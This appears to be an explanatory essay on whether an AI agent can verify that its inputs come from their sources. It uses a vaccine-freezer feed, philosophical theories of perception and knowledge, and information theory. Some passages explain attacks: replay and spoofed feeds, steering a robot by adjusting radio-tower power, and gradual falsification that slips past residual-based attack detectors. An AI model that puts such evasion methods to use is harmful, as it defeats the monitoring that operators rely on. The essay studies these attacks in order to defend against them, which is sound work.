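# Can an AI agent verify that its inputs are causally connected to their sources?

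## What an AI agent receives and what it would have to check

An AI agent is a computer system that takes in information about an environment and uses it to choose actions. A robot vacuum cleaner is an agent, and so is a language model that reads web pages and sends commands to other software. Both work from sensor readings or text rather than from the environment itself, and they act well only if these inputs come from the things they appear to describe. Whether an agent can verify this is partly an engineering question, because an attacker can forge a sensor signal or a message. It is also a version of an old philosophical question about how perceiving a thing differs from merely seeming to perceive it.

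The *source* is the thing or event in the world that an input appears to report. The *channel* is everything the input passes through between the source and the agent, including devices, software and people. The *input* is what reaches the agent. These terms come from communication theory. *Synchronizing to the Environment*, a paper on how agents learn, similarly applies Claude Shannon's model of communication to agents, with the environment as the source, the stream of sensory data as the message, and the agent as the receiver. In the paper's example, the environment moves between three hidden states, but the agent receives only zeros and ones and has to estimate from their frequencies what sort of process produces them.

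An input *tracks* its source if, had the source been different, the input would have been different in a matching way. Robert Nozick used the word for beliefs. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his account of knowledge is called "truth-tracking" because it requires that the person would not hold the belief if it were false and would hold it if it were true. Here the word applies to the input, before the agent has concluded anything from it.

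The *provenance* of an input is its causal history, meaning what produced it and what altered it on the way. *PROV-Overview* (2013), from the web standards body W3C, uses the same word for *information about* the people and processes that produced a piece of data. Every input has a causal history, but often nobody has recorded it, and a record can be wrong.

Finally, a *spoofed* input is one made by someone or something other than its apparent source to pass as genuine. The US standards agency NIST distinguishes two types in its glossary entry *spoofing*, which is written with satellite navigation in mind. Measurement spoofing sends signals or delays that cause a receiver to measure wrongly, while data spoofing feeds it incorrect digital data. With a thermometer, holding an ice pack against the probe would correspond to measurement spoofing, and forging the number after the probe has taken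 its reading would correspond to data spoofing.

### The agent loop

*From Virtual Reality to the Emerging Discipline of Perception Engineering* (LaValle, Center and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent as a loop with four steps. Here x is the state of the world, y is the input, i is the agent's internal state and u is its action.

- The world produces an input through the sensor: y = h(x).
- The agent updates its internal state from the old one and the new input: i′ = φ(i, y).
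- The agent picks an action by a fixed rule, its policy: u = π(i′).
- The action changes the world, x′ = f(x, u), and the next input comes from the changed world.

The agent never receives the state x. *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls it private from the agent, which has to build a working state from the history of its observations, actions and rewards. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) points out that an action's effects can depend on any aspect of the world, but the agent can choose the action based only on what it observes and remembers. In its example, a robot that fetches mail has a mail sensor that occasionally misreports, which leads the robot to believe wrongly that mail is waiting.

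An AI agent can receive two broad kinds of input, sensor streams and tokens. A sensor stream is a series of numbers from a device such as a camera, a pressure gauge or a wheel counter. *Tokens* are the units into which software splits text for a language model to read. Drasar (2022), in *Perception of the Environment*, makes a similar distinction for agents that defend computer networks, between physical sensors and "logical" ones, which are any data sources within software, from a list of running processes to a news feed. The same measurement can arrive as sensor data or as text. *A Systematic Survey of Text Worlds as Embodied Natural Language Environments* (2021) covers environments that an agent knows only through written descriptions, where touching an object might return "warm" and using a thermometer might return "70 °C".

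Text adds one complication. A robot's designer knows from the wiring which device a number comes from, but a line of text may not include the unit, room or time of measurement. If it does, these details are also tokens, and they arrive by the same route as the reading they describe.

### One line, five feeds

Suppose that a language-model agent monitors a vaccine freezer. It can send commands to the freezer and messages to the staff, and it receives a line of text at regular intervals. The latest line reads "-18.2 °C". The US CDC's *Vaccine Storage and Handling Toolkit* (2024) gives the proper range for a vaccine freezer as −50 to −15 °C, so the reported temperature is within range, 3.2 degrees below the upper limit.

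CDC recommends a digital data logger whose probe sits in a buffer such as glycol or glass beads, because a buffered probe stays closer to the vaccine's temperature than an ordinary thermometer, which tends to follow the air in the unit. Even when everything works, the vaccine's temperature, which is the source here, reaches the agent through the buffer, the probe, the logger, a website or download program, and whatever software writes the line. CDC also recommends an uncertainty of no more than ±0.5 °C, so a reading of −18.2 °C from a logger that meets this recommendation could mean anything from −18.7 °C to −17.7 °C.

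At least five arrangements could deliver this line.

With the *live probe*, everything works. The probe sits among the vaccine and the line follows its temperature.

In the *replay* case, someone recorded last week's lines and is sending them again under new dates. NIST's glossary entry *replay attack* describes the security version, in which an attacker captures login or access information and retransmits it to gain unauthorized access. In the cold store, someone might do this just to hide a broken freezer from an inspector.

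In the *simulation*, there is no freezer. A program computes what a freezer would do, so if the agent orders a lower temperature, the numbers fall over the next hour as they would with a real freezer. Such a program is a *simulated source*, which responds to the agent's actions as the real source would but is not that source. Whoever runs it need not intend any harm. Medici, LaValle and Sakçak (2025), in *Optimal Control of Sensor-Induced Illusions on Robotic Agents*, note that simulators and spoofers both generate stimuli for a machine, but for different purposes. A simulator should mirror real conditions well enough to test the machine without deploying it, whereas a spoofer is meant to make the machine depart from its intended function.

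In the *wrong room* case, a working probe measures the freezer next door, perhaps because a cleaner swapped two probes or a technician entered the wrong serial number.

In the *wrong scale* case, the right probe is in the right freezer and reports the temperature in Fahrenheit, but the software labels the number "°C". The agent accepts the label, but the vaccine is actually at −27.9 °C.

These cases fail, where they fail, in different places, and three questions separate them.

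| Feed | Does anything outside the channel cause the line? | Does the vaccine's present temperature cause it? | Does the agent read it correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live probe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Replay | Yes, last week's temperature | No | Right number, wrong time |
| Simulation | No, apart from the agent's own commands | No | There is no temperature to read |
| Wrong room | Yes, another freezer | No | Right number, wrong place |
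| Wrong scale | Yes | Yes | No |

In the simulation, the line tracks nothing outside the channel. Whoever wrote the program may have fitted it to measurements of real freezers, which would make those freezers part of the line's provenance in a thin sense. But the line would have read the same even if a real freezer had been warmer this morning. The agent's commands do affect the line, which is why a good simulation is so hard to tell from a real freezer.

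The replay case shows that the source must be defined by time. If the source were simply "the freezer", a recording of the freezer would count as coming from the intended source. But an agent deciding whether to raise an alarm tonight needs the present temperature, and last week's doesn't show whether the compressor is running now. The wrong-room case shows that the source must also be defined by place. That feed is live and tracks a real temperature, but it would continue to show normal readings while the vaccine thawed. An agent could therefore prove that a working probe produced its feed without learning anything about the vaccine's temperature.

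The wrong scale differs from the other cases because the line still tracks the vaccine's temperature, and anyone who knew about the wrong label could recover the true value exactly. The agent does not know about it, and the size of its error varies with the temperature. The two scales agree at −40 degrees, but when the vaccine is at a safe −20 °C, the line reads "-4.0 °C" and the agent wrongly concludes that there is an emergency.

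An attacker can also cause this kind of misreading. In an example from robotics, a robot finds its position from the strength of the signals it receives from three radio towers. Signal strength falls with the square of distance, so the robot can calculate its distance from a tower if it has the tower's transmission strength. In a simple case from LaValle and colleagues, a tower transmits at strength 1, and a robot at distance 2 measures 1/4. If someone doubles the tower's power, the robot measures 1/2, still uses a transmission strength of 1, and computes a distance of about 1.4. The signal is genuine, comes from the right tower, and varies with the robot's real distance, but the robot's conversion uses an outdated constant. Medici and colleagues turn this into a method of steering. An attacker who knows the robot's true position and policy adjusts the power of all three towers as the robot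 moves, so that it ends up at a place the attacker chose while its own estimate puts it at its goal. They assume the robot has no anti-spoofing defences, so their result shows what a mistaken calibration permits but not how often the attack would succeed against a well-defended robot.

### Being connected and being able to show it

Whether an input is connected to its source depends on how it was produced, but an agent needs evidence to show that connection. An agent reading from the live probe is connected in every respect that matters, yet it receives exactly the same line as it would if the feed were a replay, a simulation, a probe next door or a mislabelled scale. To show that the line came from the live probe, it would need further evidence that it would probably lack in the other four cases.

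LaValle and colleagues call the set of world states that could have caused an input its *preimage*. The agent computes this set with its own model of the world. If its model contains a freezer and a probe, the preimage of "-18.2 °C" is every state of the store in which the vaccine is at about that temperature. If the model doesn't contain a server that replays readings, the preimage will never include one. To describe this kind of error, LaValle and colleagues add a second model that describes the universe from outside, from what they call a god-like perspective. They call an internal state *plausible* if at least one state in the agent's own model fits it, and an *illusion* if it is plausible but does not correspond to how the universe actually is.

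An agent can test its inputs for plausibility. It keeps a set of states that the world might be in. After each action, it works out which states could have followed and removes any that the next input rules out. If no states remain, at least one of the input and the agent's model is wrong. The agent has no equivalent test for illusion, because an illusion is a relation between its internal state and the universe, and it can inspect only its internal state.

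The paper reports a real case in which researchers followed a robot vacuum cleaner with a piece of cardboard and triggered its contact sensor wherever they wanted it to register a wall. The robot treated the room as smaller than it was and reported that it had finished cleaning, although its depth sensor had detected some walls farther away.

An unverified connection can still be useful. A thermostat keeps a house warm without verifying its readings. Drasar criticizes much of the literature for assuming that sensors give an agent objective input. He is right that the assumption fails under attack, but it holds when nobody is attacking and the equipment is sound. Whether an agent can *perceive* the freezer through a connection it cannot verify depends on which theory of the right causal connection one accepts. For action, the lack of verification becomes a problem when the agent has to choose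 between two responses and the right one depends on which feed it has.

### Two ways to be wrong

Here, an agent trusts a feed when it acts as if the live probe were producing it. The agent can err by trusting a false feed or by dismissing a true one.

Suppose the freezer fails on a Saturday while a replay keeps delivering "-18.2 °C". The agent does nothing, which would be correct if the reading were genuine. The damage may stay hidden for a long time. According to CDC, vaccine that has lost potency cannot regain it, and its appearance does not reliably show how it was stored. Staff may keep giving the doses, and patients then need revaccination or, if they refuse, remain unprotected.

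Now suppose that the live probe is in place and the temperature in the line rises to "-9.0 °C". The agent has handled many exercises in which temperatures rose on cue, so it treats this as another one, and the vaccine spoils. An agent that believes the freezer is simulated might even start a defrost cycle to see what happens. The command would reach a real compressor, because an action's effects depend on the actual state of the world, regardless of what the agent believes. Claude models made this type of error in 2026, when they mistook the real internet for a simulation.

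General suspicion does not make an agent safer, because with the same evidence, any rule that makes it quicker to reject false feeds also makes it quicker to reject true ones. The agent can sometimes get more evidence, and how much it should spend depends on the stakes. Suppose the vaccine stock is worth $20,000 and sending someone to check it costs $50 (both figures are invented). If a visit would save the whole stock, it is worth the cost when the chance that the vaccine is warming without the feed showing it exceeds 50/20,000, or one in 400. An agent could therefore have good reason to send someone even if it were almost certain that its feed was genuine.

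Vaccine clinics already have a procedure that hedges in this way. When a reading goes out of range, the CDC tells staff to mark the exposed vaccine "DO NOT USE" and set it apart, but not to discard it. They then check that the probe is in the centre of the vaccine, and ask the immunization program or the manufacturer whether the doses are still good. This lets staff investigate before deciding whether the reading is true, without throwing away usable doses. But the procedure starts only when a reading is out of range, so a replay of readings from a week when the temperature stayed in range would not trigger it.

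## Which causal connection makes an input a perception of its source

According to causal theories of perception, a person sees a thing only if it helps cause the person's experience. Philosophers who accept this disagree about what kind of causation seeing requires. Their examples are mostly about human sight, but we can apply each proposal to the vaccine freezer by replacing "experience" with "input", because an AI agent's inputs have causes even if the agent has no experiences.

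Grice (1961), in *The Causal Theory of Perception*, starts with someone to whom it looks as if there is a clock on the shelf, and asks what else must be true for that person to see a clock. A real clock in front of the person's eyes is not enough. Suppose an expert stimulates the person's cortex to produce this impression while a clock happens to stand on the shelf, and the impression stays the same when someone moves the clock or takes it away. Grice thinks we would say that the person did not see the clock, because it had no part in producing the impression.

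In his second case, a man seems to see a pillar at a certain distance, and there is one there, but a mirror in between is showing him a different pillar that looks similar. He sees the reflected pillar, not the one behind the mirror. The wrong-room feed is a case of this kind. Even if both freezers were at −18.2 °C, so that the line was true of both, it would still be a reading of the freezer next door.

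The sun and the viewer's own eyes help cause a visual impression, so causing the impression is not enough to make something the object seen. The philosopher H. H. Price had suggested that a change in the sun alters all of a person's visual impressions, whereas a change in the object alters only some of them. Grice's counterexample is a dark night on which a separate concealed torch lights each of several objects. Changing one torch alters the look of only one object, yet the person does not see the torch. A logger's battery is similar, because a failing battery can spoil a single reading even though that reading is not about the battery.

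Grice therefore uses examples instead of a formula. On his account, a person perceives an object if it causes their impression in the same kind of way as a hand causes its own appearance when someone looks at it in good light. He leaves it to the specialist to explain what kind of way that is. This works for people because everyone already agrees on the clear cases. There are no agreed cases for a machine that reads temperatures from lines of text, so the specialist would have to decide what counts as perception as well as explain how it works.

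Grice also relies on what "we" would say about his examples. In *Folk intuitions about the causal theory of perception*, Roberts, Allen and Schmidtke asked people without philosophical training whether they would "see" the object in cases like his. The answers supported at most a weaker requirement, that nothing blocks the object from view. This counts against the claim that causation is part of the ordinary meaning of "see". The result matters less for the freezer, where the agent needs a reading that depends on the vaccine, whatever "see" means.

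### The right cause by the wrong route

P. F. Strawson also defended the causal theory. His minimum claim, as Hyman reports it in *The Evidence of our Senses*, is that it is a conceptual truth that a perceived object is causally responsible for the perceiver's experience. Strawson also saw that the claim needs limits. In one of his examples, a person hallucinates a brain that happens to look exactly like their own, which is causing the hallucination. The experience matches its cause, but nobody would call this seeing one's brain. In another, a memory of a past sound causes a hallucination that matches it. Hyman quotes Strawson as holding that only impressions that are in a certain sense dependable count as the perceptions they seem to be.

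Lewis (1980), in *Veridical Hallucination and Prosthetic Vision*, reuses the brain example and a visual version of the memory example. He can exclude both by requiring that the cause be part of the scene before the person's eyes. This also excludes the replay, since last week's temperature is not part of tonight's scene. But he also describes cases in which the scene itself causes a matching experience and the person still does not see. In one, a wizard stands in front of someone and casts a spell that causes random hallucinations, and by chance the hallucination is of a wizard casting a spell. In another, a blind man has electrodes in his brain that always produce the experience of the same landscape. A light meter on his head turns them on when the scene is bright enough, and he happens to be facing a landscape that matches the experience.

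Lewis calls these *veridical hallucinations*, meaning hallucinations that happen to be correct. They are also examples of what philosophers call a *deviant causal chain*, in which the right cause produces the right effect by the wrong route. Suppose a freezer has a switch among the vaccine that closes whenever the temperature is below −15 °C, and the closed switch sends the stored text "-18.2 °C". If the vaccine is at −18.2 °C tonight, its temperature has caused a true line, but the switch would have sent the same line at −40 °C.

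Lewis rejects the obvious remedy of requiring the normal route through light, retina and optic nerve, because it would also exclude a prosthetic eye, in which a small television camera feeds a computer that stimulates electrodes in the brain. He admits that such a device seems more convincing if the computer is implanted rather than carried in a knapsack, and if no part of the device has a will of its own and cooperates because it wants to. But he sees no real need for any limit on how the device works. If he is right, the unusual route from a vaccine to a language model through a logger and a website is not in itself an obstacle to perception.

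A good record doesn't settle whether a process is sight either. Someone could have hallucinations that happen to match the scene for years without seeing it. A prosthetic eye with a loose wire gives real sight for as long as the wire touches its contact, even if that happens only once. Lewis concludes that sight depends on how the same process would have responded if the present scene had been different.

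### What the input would have been

Lewis states the required pattern as follows. Let C be a large class of scenes that might have been before the person's eyes, divided into many subclasses that do not overlap. Let E(s) be the experience that scene s would cause. The pattern holds if:

1. for every scene s in C, E(s) closely matches s;
2. for any scenes s and t in different subclasses, E(s) ≠ E(t).

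The person sees if the actual scene causes a matching experience as part of such a pattern. The second condition is needed because an experience of total darkness matches every dark scene and so doesn't distinguish between them. "Large", "many" and "closely" are matters of degree, so Lewis expects borderline cases. A live line printed to a tenth of a degree can take 351 values between −50.0 and −15.0 °C, while the switch with the stored text has one value for that whole range.

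The pattern need not cover every possible scene. Lewis imagines a man who has to do business with Martians but can't stand the sight of them, so he has himself hypnotized to see a black cat whenever a Martian is present. When no Martians are around, he sees perfectly well. Similarly, suppose a filter in a feed passes on every reading at or below −15 °C and replaces every warmer one with "-18.2 °C". By Lewis's test, the agent perceives the temperature while the vaccine is cold, but stops perceiving it when the vaccine warms past −15 °C, which is when the agent needs to raise an alarm. An input can therefore be a perception of its source and still be useless for the decision the agent has to make.

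The dependence also has to run from the source to the input. In another of Lewis's cases, a computer predicts a person's random hallucinations from his brain states and lights up a screen to match them. His experience always matches the screen, but he does not see it, because earlier brain states cause both the experience and the display. Someone could create the same situation in the cold store by replaying last week's lines and running the compressor so that the real temperature follows the recording. The agent would not perceive any of the temperatures, even though every line would be true.

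In Lewis's last and hardest case, a person's eyes work normally and the scene causes a matching experience, but a censor is standing by who would produce exactly the same experience if the scene were any different. Since the scene is the right one, the censor does nothing. Lewis concludes that this is veridical hallucination, even though it differs from ordinary sight only by the presence of the idle censor. He argues that the censor's idleness is one of the causes of the match and would have ended if the scene had changed, so it is wrong to hold it fixed when asking what the person would then have experienced. The deciding fact for Lewis is that the person has no capacity at all to tell one scene from another by sight.

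Later work on this verdict includes *Censored Vision*, which separates the mechanism of sight from outside interference that can destroy the dependence the mechanism would otherwise provide. That distinction explains why the opposite answer is appealing, since nothing is wrong with the censored person's eyes. But for an agent guarding vaccine, a working probe behind a total censor is no more useful than a broken one.

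*Perception as Controlled Hallucination* also questions the emphasis on dependence, arguing that a perceived thing must actively produce the experience, not just make a difference to it. Since absences produce nothing, some apparent perceptions would be veridical hallucinations. A logger might, for example, save power by transmitting only when the temperature departs from a forecast, while software writes the forecast value whenever the logger sends nothing. As long as the logger works, the line depends on the temperature in the way Lewis requires, but on a night when the forecast is right, no signal has come from the vaccine. The dependence seems to matter more than the transmission for deciding whether to trust the line. The weakness of this design is that the logger also sends nothing when its battery is dead.

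### From perceiving to knowing

An agent can perceive the vaccine's temperature without knowing it, for example if it has good reason to think the feed is a replay. Several theories of knowledge add conditions to the causal idea or replace it with a related one.

In *A Causal Theory of Knowing* (1967), Alvin Goldman proposed that a person S knows that p if and only if the fact that p is causally connected in an appropriate way to S's belief that p. If the belief rests on inference, S must also correctly reconstruct the important links in the causal chain. In Goldman's example, a reporter observes that p, but a misprint makes the newspaper story say that not-p. A careless reader misses the word "not" and believes that p. The fact caused the reader's true belief, but the reader is wrong about how it did so and therefore does not know that p. Similarly, an agent that reads the right temperature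 because two labelling errors cancel out does not know the temperature.

Goldman later argued that a belief can be caused by its source in the normal way and still not be knowledge. In *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* (1976), Henry drives through a district full of papier-mâché façades that look exactly like barns from the road. By luck, he looks at the one real barn. The barn causes his belief in the normal way, but Goldman denies that Henry knows it is a barn, because he could not have told it from the façades nearby. The façades prevent knowledge only if they are a relevant possibility, and their presence in the district makes them one. The same live freezer feed might therefore give knowledge in an ordinary clinic but not in a test centre where most of the feeds are simulations.

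Robert Nozick's truth-tracking account, in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), drops the causal connection and keeps the dependence. Besides requiring that p is true and that S believes it by some method M, he sets two conditions, where "A □→ B" means that if A were the case, B would be:

- ¬p □→ S does not believe p by M;
- p □→ S believes p by M.

In both, S goes on using the same method. The filter that hides warm readings shows a strange consequence of these conditions. Suppose that the vaccine is at −18.2 °C and the agent believes the line. Had the temperature been slightly different, say −18.4 °C, the line would have shown that, so by Nozick's conditions the agent knows that the vaccine is at −18.2 °C. But if the vaccine had been warmer than −15 °C, the filter would have written "-18.2 °C" and the agent would still have believed that the vaccine was no warmer than −15 °C. The agent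 therefore knows the exact temperature but does not know that it is no higher than −15 °C, although the second follows from the first. Nozick accepted that someone can know one thing without knowing what follows from it, and many critics have taken this as a reason to reject his theory.

Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) puts the condition on the signal. A signal r carries the information that a source s is F if and only if

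P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1.

Here k is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities at the source. Suppose a peanut is under one of four shells, and two observers see that the third shell is empty. The observer who already knows that the first two are empty learns that the peanut is under the fourth, but the other observer does not. For Dretske, knowledge is belief caused by information.

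Dretske requires a probability of 1 because information should survive copying. If each of six links in a chain were reliable with probability 0.99, the probability at the far end could be as low as 0.99⁶, or about 0.94. With a threshold of 0.95, every link would pass but the whole chain could fail. However, no real device seems to meet Dretske's condition unless one sets aside some of the ways it might fail, as he does by treating the working parts of the channel as fixed.

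The table applies the theories to the five feeds. The vaccine is at −18.2 °C in the live, replay and wrong-room cases, so the agent's belief about the temperature is true in all three, and falsity can't be the reason any of them fails to be perception. The belief is false in the other two, because the simulation has no vaccine and in the wrong-scale case the vaccine is at −27.9 °C.

| Feed | Grice: is the vaccine perceived? | Lewis: does the pattern hold? | Goldman (1967) and Nozick: does the agent know the temperature? | Dretske: does the line carry the temperature? |
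|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live probe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if nothing else could have sent the line |
| Replay | Unclear: the vaccine caused the line, but last week | No | No | No |
| Simulation | No | No | No | No |
| Wrong room | No, the other freezer is | No | No | No, only the other freezer's |
| Wrong scale | Yes, with distortion | Not as it stands | No, the belief is false | Yes, as −27.9 °C |

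The theories disagree most clearly about the wrong scale. Grice allows that people wearing distorting spectacles see objects even if they can't recognize them. Lewis leaves open whether someone could see through an experience that systematically fails to match the scene, and he considers this only for a subject who knows how to correct for the mismatch. For Dretske, the information reaches the agent, which then misreads it. The feed can therefore succeed under a theory of perception but fail under a theory of knowledge, and an engineer who tests only whether the line varies with the vaccine's temperature will miss the fault.

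Goldman's first theory and Nozick's give the same result for the five feeds but different results for the total censor. The vaccine's temperature causes the agent's belief through a working probe, which seems to satisfy Goldman's 1967 condition, but Nozick's condition fails because the agent would have believed the same thing at any temperature. Dretske disagrees with the causal theorists about the freezer that follows a recording. If the compressor control is perfect, the line gives the temperature with probability 1, and Dretske accepts that information can pass between two things that merely share a cause.

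### Whether seeing and hallucinating have anything in common

All of this assumes that the same experience could have come from a clock or from an electrode, which disjunctivists deny. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Disjunctive Theory of Perception* traces the view to J. M. Hinton, who argued that a statement about how things look means only that the person is either perceiving something or having an illusion or hallucination, and does not describe a mental event that occurs in both cases.

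John McDowell applied the idea to the theory of knowledge in *Criteria, Defeasibility, and Knowledge* (1982). He wrote that when it appears to someone that things are a certain way, this is either a mere appearance or the fact itself becoming manifest to that person. Someone who sees a clock therefore has a better reason to believe it is there than someone who hallucinates one, even if both would describe their situation in the same words. M. G. F. Martin argued in *The Limits of Self-Awareness* (2004) that hallucinating a clock may have nothing in common with seeing one except that the person cannot tell the two apart by reflection.

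Haddock and Macpherson describe how Paul Snowdon used disjunctivism against Grice and Strawson's causal theory of perception. One form of the objection starts from a principle associated with Hume, that a cause and its effect must each be able to exist without the other. Nobody can see a clock unless there is a clock, so by this principle the clock can't cause the seeing of it. A causal theorist might reply that the clock causes a visual experience, which could have occurred without the clock. But disjunctivists deny that seeing and hallucinating have such an experience in common.

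*Perception and the Ontology of Causation* (2011) reviews attempts to reconcile the two sides. Strawson saw no serious difficulty, and drew a parallel with Gibbon, who could not be the historian of the fall of the Roman Empire unless the empire had fallen, even though the fall and his writing were separate events linked by a causal chain. According to the paper, a determined disjunctivist will reject the parallel because she holds that seeing cannot be described at all without mentioning the thing seen. William Child suggested that an object might cause the whole state of affairs of someone's seeing it, as the bombing of Pearl Harbor might be said to have caused the war it was part of. But the bombing and the war are both events, whereas a thing seen, such as a clock, is an object.

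The paper's own answer is that causation does not always hold between particular events. Facts can also be causes, as when a match lights because someone struck it, and the principle about independent existence does not apply to every causal relation involving facts. A person can then see the clock because it is there, without having an inner experience that could have occurred without the clock. This seems the best reply, since it keeps the causal claim without asking the disjunctivist to give up her view.

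Part of the dispute is easy to settle for software, because the live probe and the replay deliver the same line, so the two agents have an input in common. A disjunctivist could still say that only one of them is in touch with the vaccine, and that this agent has a better reason for its belief. But that agent could not tell that its input came from the live probe.

Hyman raises a related objection to the causal theory itself. If seeing a table means that the table causes one's experience, then the belief "I can see a table" is a belief about causes, and it needs evidence. One can watch a boulder flatten a hut, but it is implausible that one can watch a table produce one's experience of it. Grice had set out a similar sceptical argument. People can infer fire from smoke because they have also found fires in other ways, but if they could learn about material objects only through sense impressions,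 nobody could ever check the connection. Grice lists possible replies without endorsing any, including that a perceptual claim should be accepted until there is a specific reason to doubt it. A freezer feed is easier to check in one respect, because a person can walk into the cold store and look.

### Words as inputs

Much of what a language-model agent receives has passed through people. Goldman's 1967 paper treats testimony as a longer causal chain. A fact causes a witness to believe it, the belief causes the witness to report it, and the hearer infers first that the witness believes it and then that it is true. If each inference is warranted, the hearer knows the fact. Each person adds more ways for the chain to fail, because a witness can be mistaken or lie.

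Suppose a nurse reads the freezer's display every hour and types the number into a message to the agent. A part with a will of its own, such as the nurse, makes a prosthetic eye seem less convincing as a case of seeing, but Lewis thinks even the least convincing prosthetic vision is convincing enough. His test is whether she would have typed a different number if the display had shown one. If so, the message depends on the temperature much as a logger's line does. If she types "-18.2 °C" out of habit without looking, the message doesn't depend on the temperature, even on nights when the number is right. One may prefer to call her message testimony rather than perception, but the dependence is the same.

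A prior question is whether words mean anything to a language model. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning, which they define as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns, then cuts it and answers one islander while posing as the other. The octopus can manage small talk, but when the islander reports a bear attack and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it cannot help, because it has never connected the words with bears or sticks. The islander is receiving spoofed input and finds out only when a question requires knowledge of the world.

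In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen reply with the causal theory of reference, which Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed. On this theory, a name refers to a person because its use goes back through a chain of speakers to an occasion when someone gave that person the name. A speaker can refer to the mathematician Peano even if the speaker knows almost nothing about him or has false beliefs about him. Putnam used the same idea to argue that a brain that had always lived in a vat could not refer to real vats. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that people wrote the text a model is trained on, and many of them were using the words to refer. If that is enough to make the model part of the chain, its word "Peano" refers to Peano. They leave open what else belonging to a linguistic community might require.

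Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy (2024) replied that the argument works for a narrow class of expressions, such as proper names, and does not support general conclusions about reference in language models. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald (2024) raised a difficulty for the view that a model only passes on meanings from its sources, as a photocopier would. Models can make up a new name for a new thing, and no earlier human use can explain what that name refers to. One possible explanation is that the models have intentions of their own, but that depends on a contested theory of what having intentions requires. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill had argued in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) that much of meaning lies in how concepts relate to each other, and that models may capture some of it without any link to objects.

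The octopus argument looks weaker against an agent that receives live readings and can send commands, since the agent has more than the form of language to work with. But even if Mandelkern and Linzen are completely right, that would not help the agent verify a feed. A causal chain of naming can fix what a word refers to without making any particular sentence depend on that thing's current state. If the staff call one unit "Freezer 2", a replayed line that begins "Freezer 2" is still about that freezer, and a programmer who copies the label into a simulation may also produce lines about it. The agent would understand all of these lines correctly and still not know how cold the vaccine is.

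## What the inputs alone can show

Testing a feed for plausibility needs no extra equipment and catches many careless fakes. Buffered vaccine doesn't cool from −18.2 to −40 °C in a minute, so a feed that shows such a drop contains at least one wrong reading.

An agent that has kept its past readings may be able to use them to detect a replay. Suppose that noise makes each hourly reading equally likely to take any of five values. A day's 24 readings would then match those from the same day a week earlier by chance about once in 6 × 10¹⁶ cases, so the agent can recognize a copy. This doesn't work if the recording was made before the agent started work, or if the attacker adds a little fresh noise.

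*Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models* (Anand, Nguyen and Pappas, 2026) describes a more general method, which engineers use to monitor power grids and factories. A detector predicts the next reading and subtracts the prediction from the reading that arrives, which gives the *residual*. For a single sensor, the detector squares the residual, divides by the residual's usual variance, and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold. Suppose the freezer's residuals have a standard deviation of 0.5 °C and the detector predicts −18.2 °C. A reading of −16.7 °C then scores 1.5²/0.5² = 9. A threshold of 6.6 would flag this reading, and would also flag 1% of genuine readings if the noise is normally distributed.

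An attacker who knows the detector's model can avoid setting off the alarm by changing the readings gradually. Each false reading makes the operator's estimate slightly wrong, which shifts the next prediction, so the attacker can falsify the next reading a little more without producing a large residual. Anand and colleagues work out the most damaging attack of this kind, then add a second detector based on TimesFM, a general forecasting model from Google that doesn't rely on a model of the plant. In simulations of a small power grid, the second detector caught attacks that the first missed. But Anand and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know about the second detector. A fake that passes one test may fail another, but this leaves open whether some fakes would pass every test.

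### When no test can work

An agent cannot distinguish some fake channels from genuine ones by its inputs alone. Let a *history* h be the whole sequence of the agent's actions and inputs, and let G(h) and F(h) be its probabilities under the genuine and the fake channel. Suppose G(h) = F(h) for every history, however the agent chooses its actions. A test is a rule that calls certain histories fake. The chance that it does so is the total probability of those histories, which is the same for both channels. A test that catches 90% of fakes would therefore also reject 90% of genuine feeds. More computing power would not help. Random probing would help only if the fake responded differently to some action, which the assumption rules out.

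Suppose someone repeatedly flips a fair coin where the agent can't see it. A correct sensor sends 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and an inverted sensor does the reverse. An unrelated device ignores this coin and reports flips of another fair coin. Each of the three produces any given sequence of n digits with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the agent can't tell from the digits which one it has.

Yet they differ completely in what they carry about the source. *Mutual information* measures how much an input Y reduces uncertainty about a source S:

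I(S; Y) = H(S) − H(S | Y).

Here H(S) is the uncertainty about S before the input arrives, and H(S | Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A fair flip has one bit of uncertainty. The inverted sensor removes all of it, as the correct sensor does, because anyone who knows about the inversion can recover each flip. The unrelated device removes none. The inverted sensor resembles the freezer feed with the wrong temperature scale, and the unrelated device resembles the simulation.

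Knowing something about the source helps the agent. If it knows that the coin lands heads 70% of the time, it should expect about 70 ones in 100 flips from the correct sensor, 30 from the inverted one and 50 from the unrelated fair coin. But a device that flips its own 70% coin would produce the same statistics as the correct sensor while carrying no information about the source. The agent also couldn't have learned the 70% figure from this feed alone, because it would first have needed to know that the feed was genuine.

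### Fakes that are nearly right

Most fakes get some probabilities slightly wrong. The *total variation distance* between the two channels is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of histories A:

TV = max over A of |G(A) − F(A)|.

Suppose that genuine and fake feeds are equally likely, and a test classifies a feed as fake when its history is in a set A. If F(A) and G(A) are the probabilities that a fake and a genuine feed produce a history in A, the test is right with probability ½F(A) + ½(1 − G(A)) = ½(1 + F(A) − G(A)). Accuracy is highest when A contains every history that is more probable under the fake, and it then equals ½(1 + TV), where TV is the total variation distance between F and G. For example, if the genuine coin is fair and the fake lands heads 60% of the time, TV for one flip is 0.1. The best possible accuracy is then 55%, which the test reaches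 by classifying the feed as fake whenever the coin lands heads.

TV is hard to calculate for long histories, so researchers often use the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

KL(G‖F) = Σ G(h) ln(G(h)/F(h)), summed over all histories h.

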